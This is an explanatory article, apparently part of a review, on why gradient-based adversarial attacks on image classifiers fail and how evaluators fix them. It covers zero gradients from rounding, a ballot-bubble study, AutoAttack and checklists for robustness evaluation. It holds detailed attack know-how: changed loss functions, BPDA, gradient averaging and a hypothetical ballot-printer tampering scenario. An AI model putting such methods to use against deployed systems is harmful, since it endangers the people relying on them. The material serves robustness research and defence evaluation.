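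Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the image. Two such defences tried to return the image to the data manifold first. PixelDefend changed the image to make it more probable, and BPDA cut the defence's accuracy from 46 to 9 per cent. Defense-GAN replaced each MNIST digit with a close match produced by an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search for the closest match would have left unchanged. The actual search was too imprecise to preserve these examples, so the team used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45 per cent of the digits. Even so, returning images to a learned manifold can't remove the errors that a classifier makes on that manifold.

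### Ballot marks and rounding errors

Gradients can also vanish in networks that have no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of model to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. None of the models is used in real counting machines. Their hypothetical attacker works at a ballot printer and adds a faint pattern to empty bubbles so that the machine reads them as votes. They calculated that if the machine misread a tenth of the altered bubbles, this could reverse the result of a race with a two-point margin where 12 per cent of voters leave the contest blank.

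They trained each model once on clearly blank or filled bubbles and once on a larger set with borderline marks, then attacked it with APGD. At a budget of 255/255, an attacker may turn any image into any other, so accuracy should be zero. With the usual cross-entropy loss, five of the twelve models kept some accuracy:

| Model | Training images | Images with zero gradient at the start (of 1,000) | Accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Accuracy, changed loss (%) |
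|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Clear marks | 500 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | With borderline marks | 498 | 50.0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | With borderline marks | not reported | 45.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Clear marks | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | With borderline marks | 179 | 64.4 | 0 |

The cause was extreme confidence combined with rounding. Let s be the score of the correct class minus that of the other class, and p the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

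∇L = −(1 − p)∇s.

For one borderline mark, the two scores from ResNet-20 were 49.2 and −48.6, which makes 1 − p about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The usual 32-bit format stores numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded this one to zero, which made the whole gradient zero. For a similar-looking mark, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1, and 1 − p was about 10⁻¹⁶. That was large enough for an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so can use tiny values as long as they aren't zero.

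Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by maximising −s instead. Its gradient is −∇s, which has the same direction as before but lacks the factor that rounds to zero. In exact arithmetic, an ℓ∞ attack from the same starting point would follow the same path with either loss, so the difference between the last two columns must come almost entirely from rounding. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers this kind of error more generally and describes MIFPE, an earlier loss function designed to reduce it.

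The repair mattered less at small budgets. At 8/255, where the pattern was invisible on a screen, the repair lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks from 30.4 per cent to zero, but changed the other eleven results by at most 0.3 points. The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks still classified every image correctly at that budget, so some of the apparent robustness was probably real. Printing and scanning weakened the attack further. At 16/255, the printed patterns fooled a linear classifier every time and one of the two transformers on 86 per cent of blank bubbles, but they never fooled SimpleCNN or VGG-16.

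### More steps or a different loss

Adversarial examples exist for both the ballot networks and the networks that collapsed during FGSM training, but a gradient attack misses them. The two cases need different remedies. When a single step fails because of curvature, as it did in the collapsed networks, taking more and shorter steps is enough.

If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD computes

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · 0 ) = x_t,

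and the thousandth step starts where the first one did. A random start helps only if it happens to land outside the saturated region. The attacker has to change the loss or use an attack that doesn't need gradients.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested published defences on 100 images each in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). Running PGD for 100 steps instead of ten reduced the accuracy of one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions, from 48 per cent to zero. Defensive distillation, which makes the final layer of a network saturate, kept 95 per cent accuracy in the original test. APGD with cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size, did no better, leaving accuracy at 99 per cent. Computing the loss from the logits instead of the softmax probabilities reduced it to 1 per cent.

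Some defences need a third remedy, which is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. A k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its predictions jump whenever the set of winners changes. Its gradient is nonzero but valid only in a tiny region around the image. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on such a network for 400 steps instead of the original 40, and the loss fluctuated wildly without rising reliably. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies at each step, which revealed the slope over a distance comparable to the perturbation budget. With 100 steps, the averaged attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Shorter steps would not have helped, because the useful slope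 appears only over that larger distance.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators could run a strong test without choosing any settings. It counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds.

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** guards against a badly chosen step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at preset checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far.
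2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** guards against saturation and large logits. If the logits in decreasing order are z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and the image is still classified correctly, the basic DLR loss is −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃). Logits of 10, 6 and 2 give −0.5, and so do logits of 100, 60 and 20. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the decision boundary. It guards against cases where maximising a loss within a fixed budget works poorly, but it still needs gradients of the logits.
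4. **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so it guards against gradients that are missing or misleading.

A network with two classes has no third logit, which is why Mahmood and colleagues kept only the top half of the DLR fraction.

The component attacks fail on different networks. On one defence by Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 89 per cent, while APGD with DLR reduced it to zero. On a k-winners network, Square Attack was strongest, reducing accuracy to 20 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for APGD with DLR. FAB did not fool that network on any image. For 13 of 49 deterministic networks, accuracy under the combined attacks was more than ten points lower than reported.

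AutoAttack remains the standard test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also rely on it. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a review with a testing tool, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

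It can overstate robustness considerably. AutoAttack left the k-winners network with 18.5 per cent accuracy, whereas the averaged attack of Tramèr and colleagues left almost none, although the two teams may have tested different trained copies. Pintor and colleagues found similar gaps when they ran the two APGD components alone:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy (%) | APGD, DLR (%) | Attack adapted to the defence (%) |
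|---|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Detector that rejects suspicious images | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression before classifying | 51 | 70 | 1 |

The figures are accuracies under attack. APGD could not compute gradients through the compression, so Pintor and colleagues ran it on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. They did not include FAB or Square Attack, and the full AutoAttack might have lowered the accuracies further. They also warn that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so anyone who transfers its output to another model is partly testing unaltered images.

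### Checks that expose a failed attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a list of checks, each of which would have revealed the flaw in some published evaluation. The most useful ones here are these:

| What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | The iterative attack is stuck or has a bad step size |
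| Success rises with the budget | The attack overshoots or gets stuck |
| An unlimited budget reduces accuracy to zero | The attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack had not finished |
| Gradient-free and transfer attacks do worse than gradient attacks | The gradients are masked |
| The attack takes the whole defence into account | The test covers a different system from the one in the claim |

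FGSM can fail the second check by overshooting, as it did on the collapsed networks. The third check doesn't require a budget of 255/255, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on those.

The results in the thermometer encoding paper fail the fifth check. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced the defence's accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80 per cent. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide cases where only the gradient-free attack succeeds. A defence can fail this check by a small margin and still be robust. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left 88.6 per cent accuracy and both versions of APGD left 90.6 per cent, so the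 gradient attacks could have been stronger, but the network was still robust to all three attacks.

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into automatic warnings. The warning for unlimited budgets went off for all six recent robust models they tried, and they concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because they ran this check on only ten images per model, and an unlimited attack can get stuck in regions that a limited attack never enters. The warning is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the accuracy at 8/255 is wrong.

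The hardest check to carry out is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had done some adaptive testing. Those designers had often reused an attack that someone else had built for an earlier defence.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues audited was a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71 per cent of attacks at 8/255. It catches PGD easily because PGD produces unusually confident mistakes, and it catches attacks that look for the smallest perturbation because they stop so close to the decision boundary that noise undoes them. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its scores matched those of an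 ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17 per cent of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. They found no single method that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

### The checks on one ballot network

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the ResNet-20 that Mahmood and colleagues trained with borderline marks. The first three attacks use cross-entropy.

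| Budget | FGSM | PGD | APGD | APGD, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 75.1 | 16.6 | 30.4 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 66.8 | 16.6 | 64.7 | 0 |
| 32/255 | 65.2 | 16.6 | 64.7 | 0 |
| 64/255 | 64.2 | 16.6 | 64.5 | 0 |
| 255/255 | 48.0 | 16.6 | 64.4 | 0 |

PGD beats FGSM at every budget, so it passes the first check. It fails the next two because its success rate never rises as the budget grows, and 16.6 per cent of images survive even an unlimited budget. That is close to the 17.9 per cent of images (179 of 1,000) whose gradient was zero at the start, so PGD probably never moved most of the images that survived.

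APGD fails all three checks. The network's accuracy under APGD rises as the budget grows, and at the largest budget it is 16 points higher than under FGSM. APGD's first step, like FGSM's, is long enough to reach the edge of the budget, and if the gradient there is zero, the attack may make little further progress. This could explain why APGD does about as well as FGSM between 16/255 and 64/255. Mahmood and colleagues did not report a gradient-free or transfer attack on this network, so the fifth check is unresolved. The changed loss is the adaptation that the last check requires, and it shows that the network has no robustness even at 4/255.

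The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks fails the first check even more plainly. With an unlimited budget, it kept 100 per cent accuracy under PGD and APGD but 0 per cent under FGSM. FGSM's success is suspicious, because a zero gradient should have stopped it too. At all six budgets, accuracy under FGSM is within 0.3 points of accuracy under APGD with the changed loss, so the FGSM run may not have used the cross-entropy loss that the paper names.
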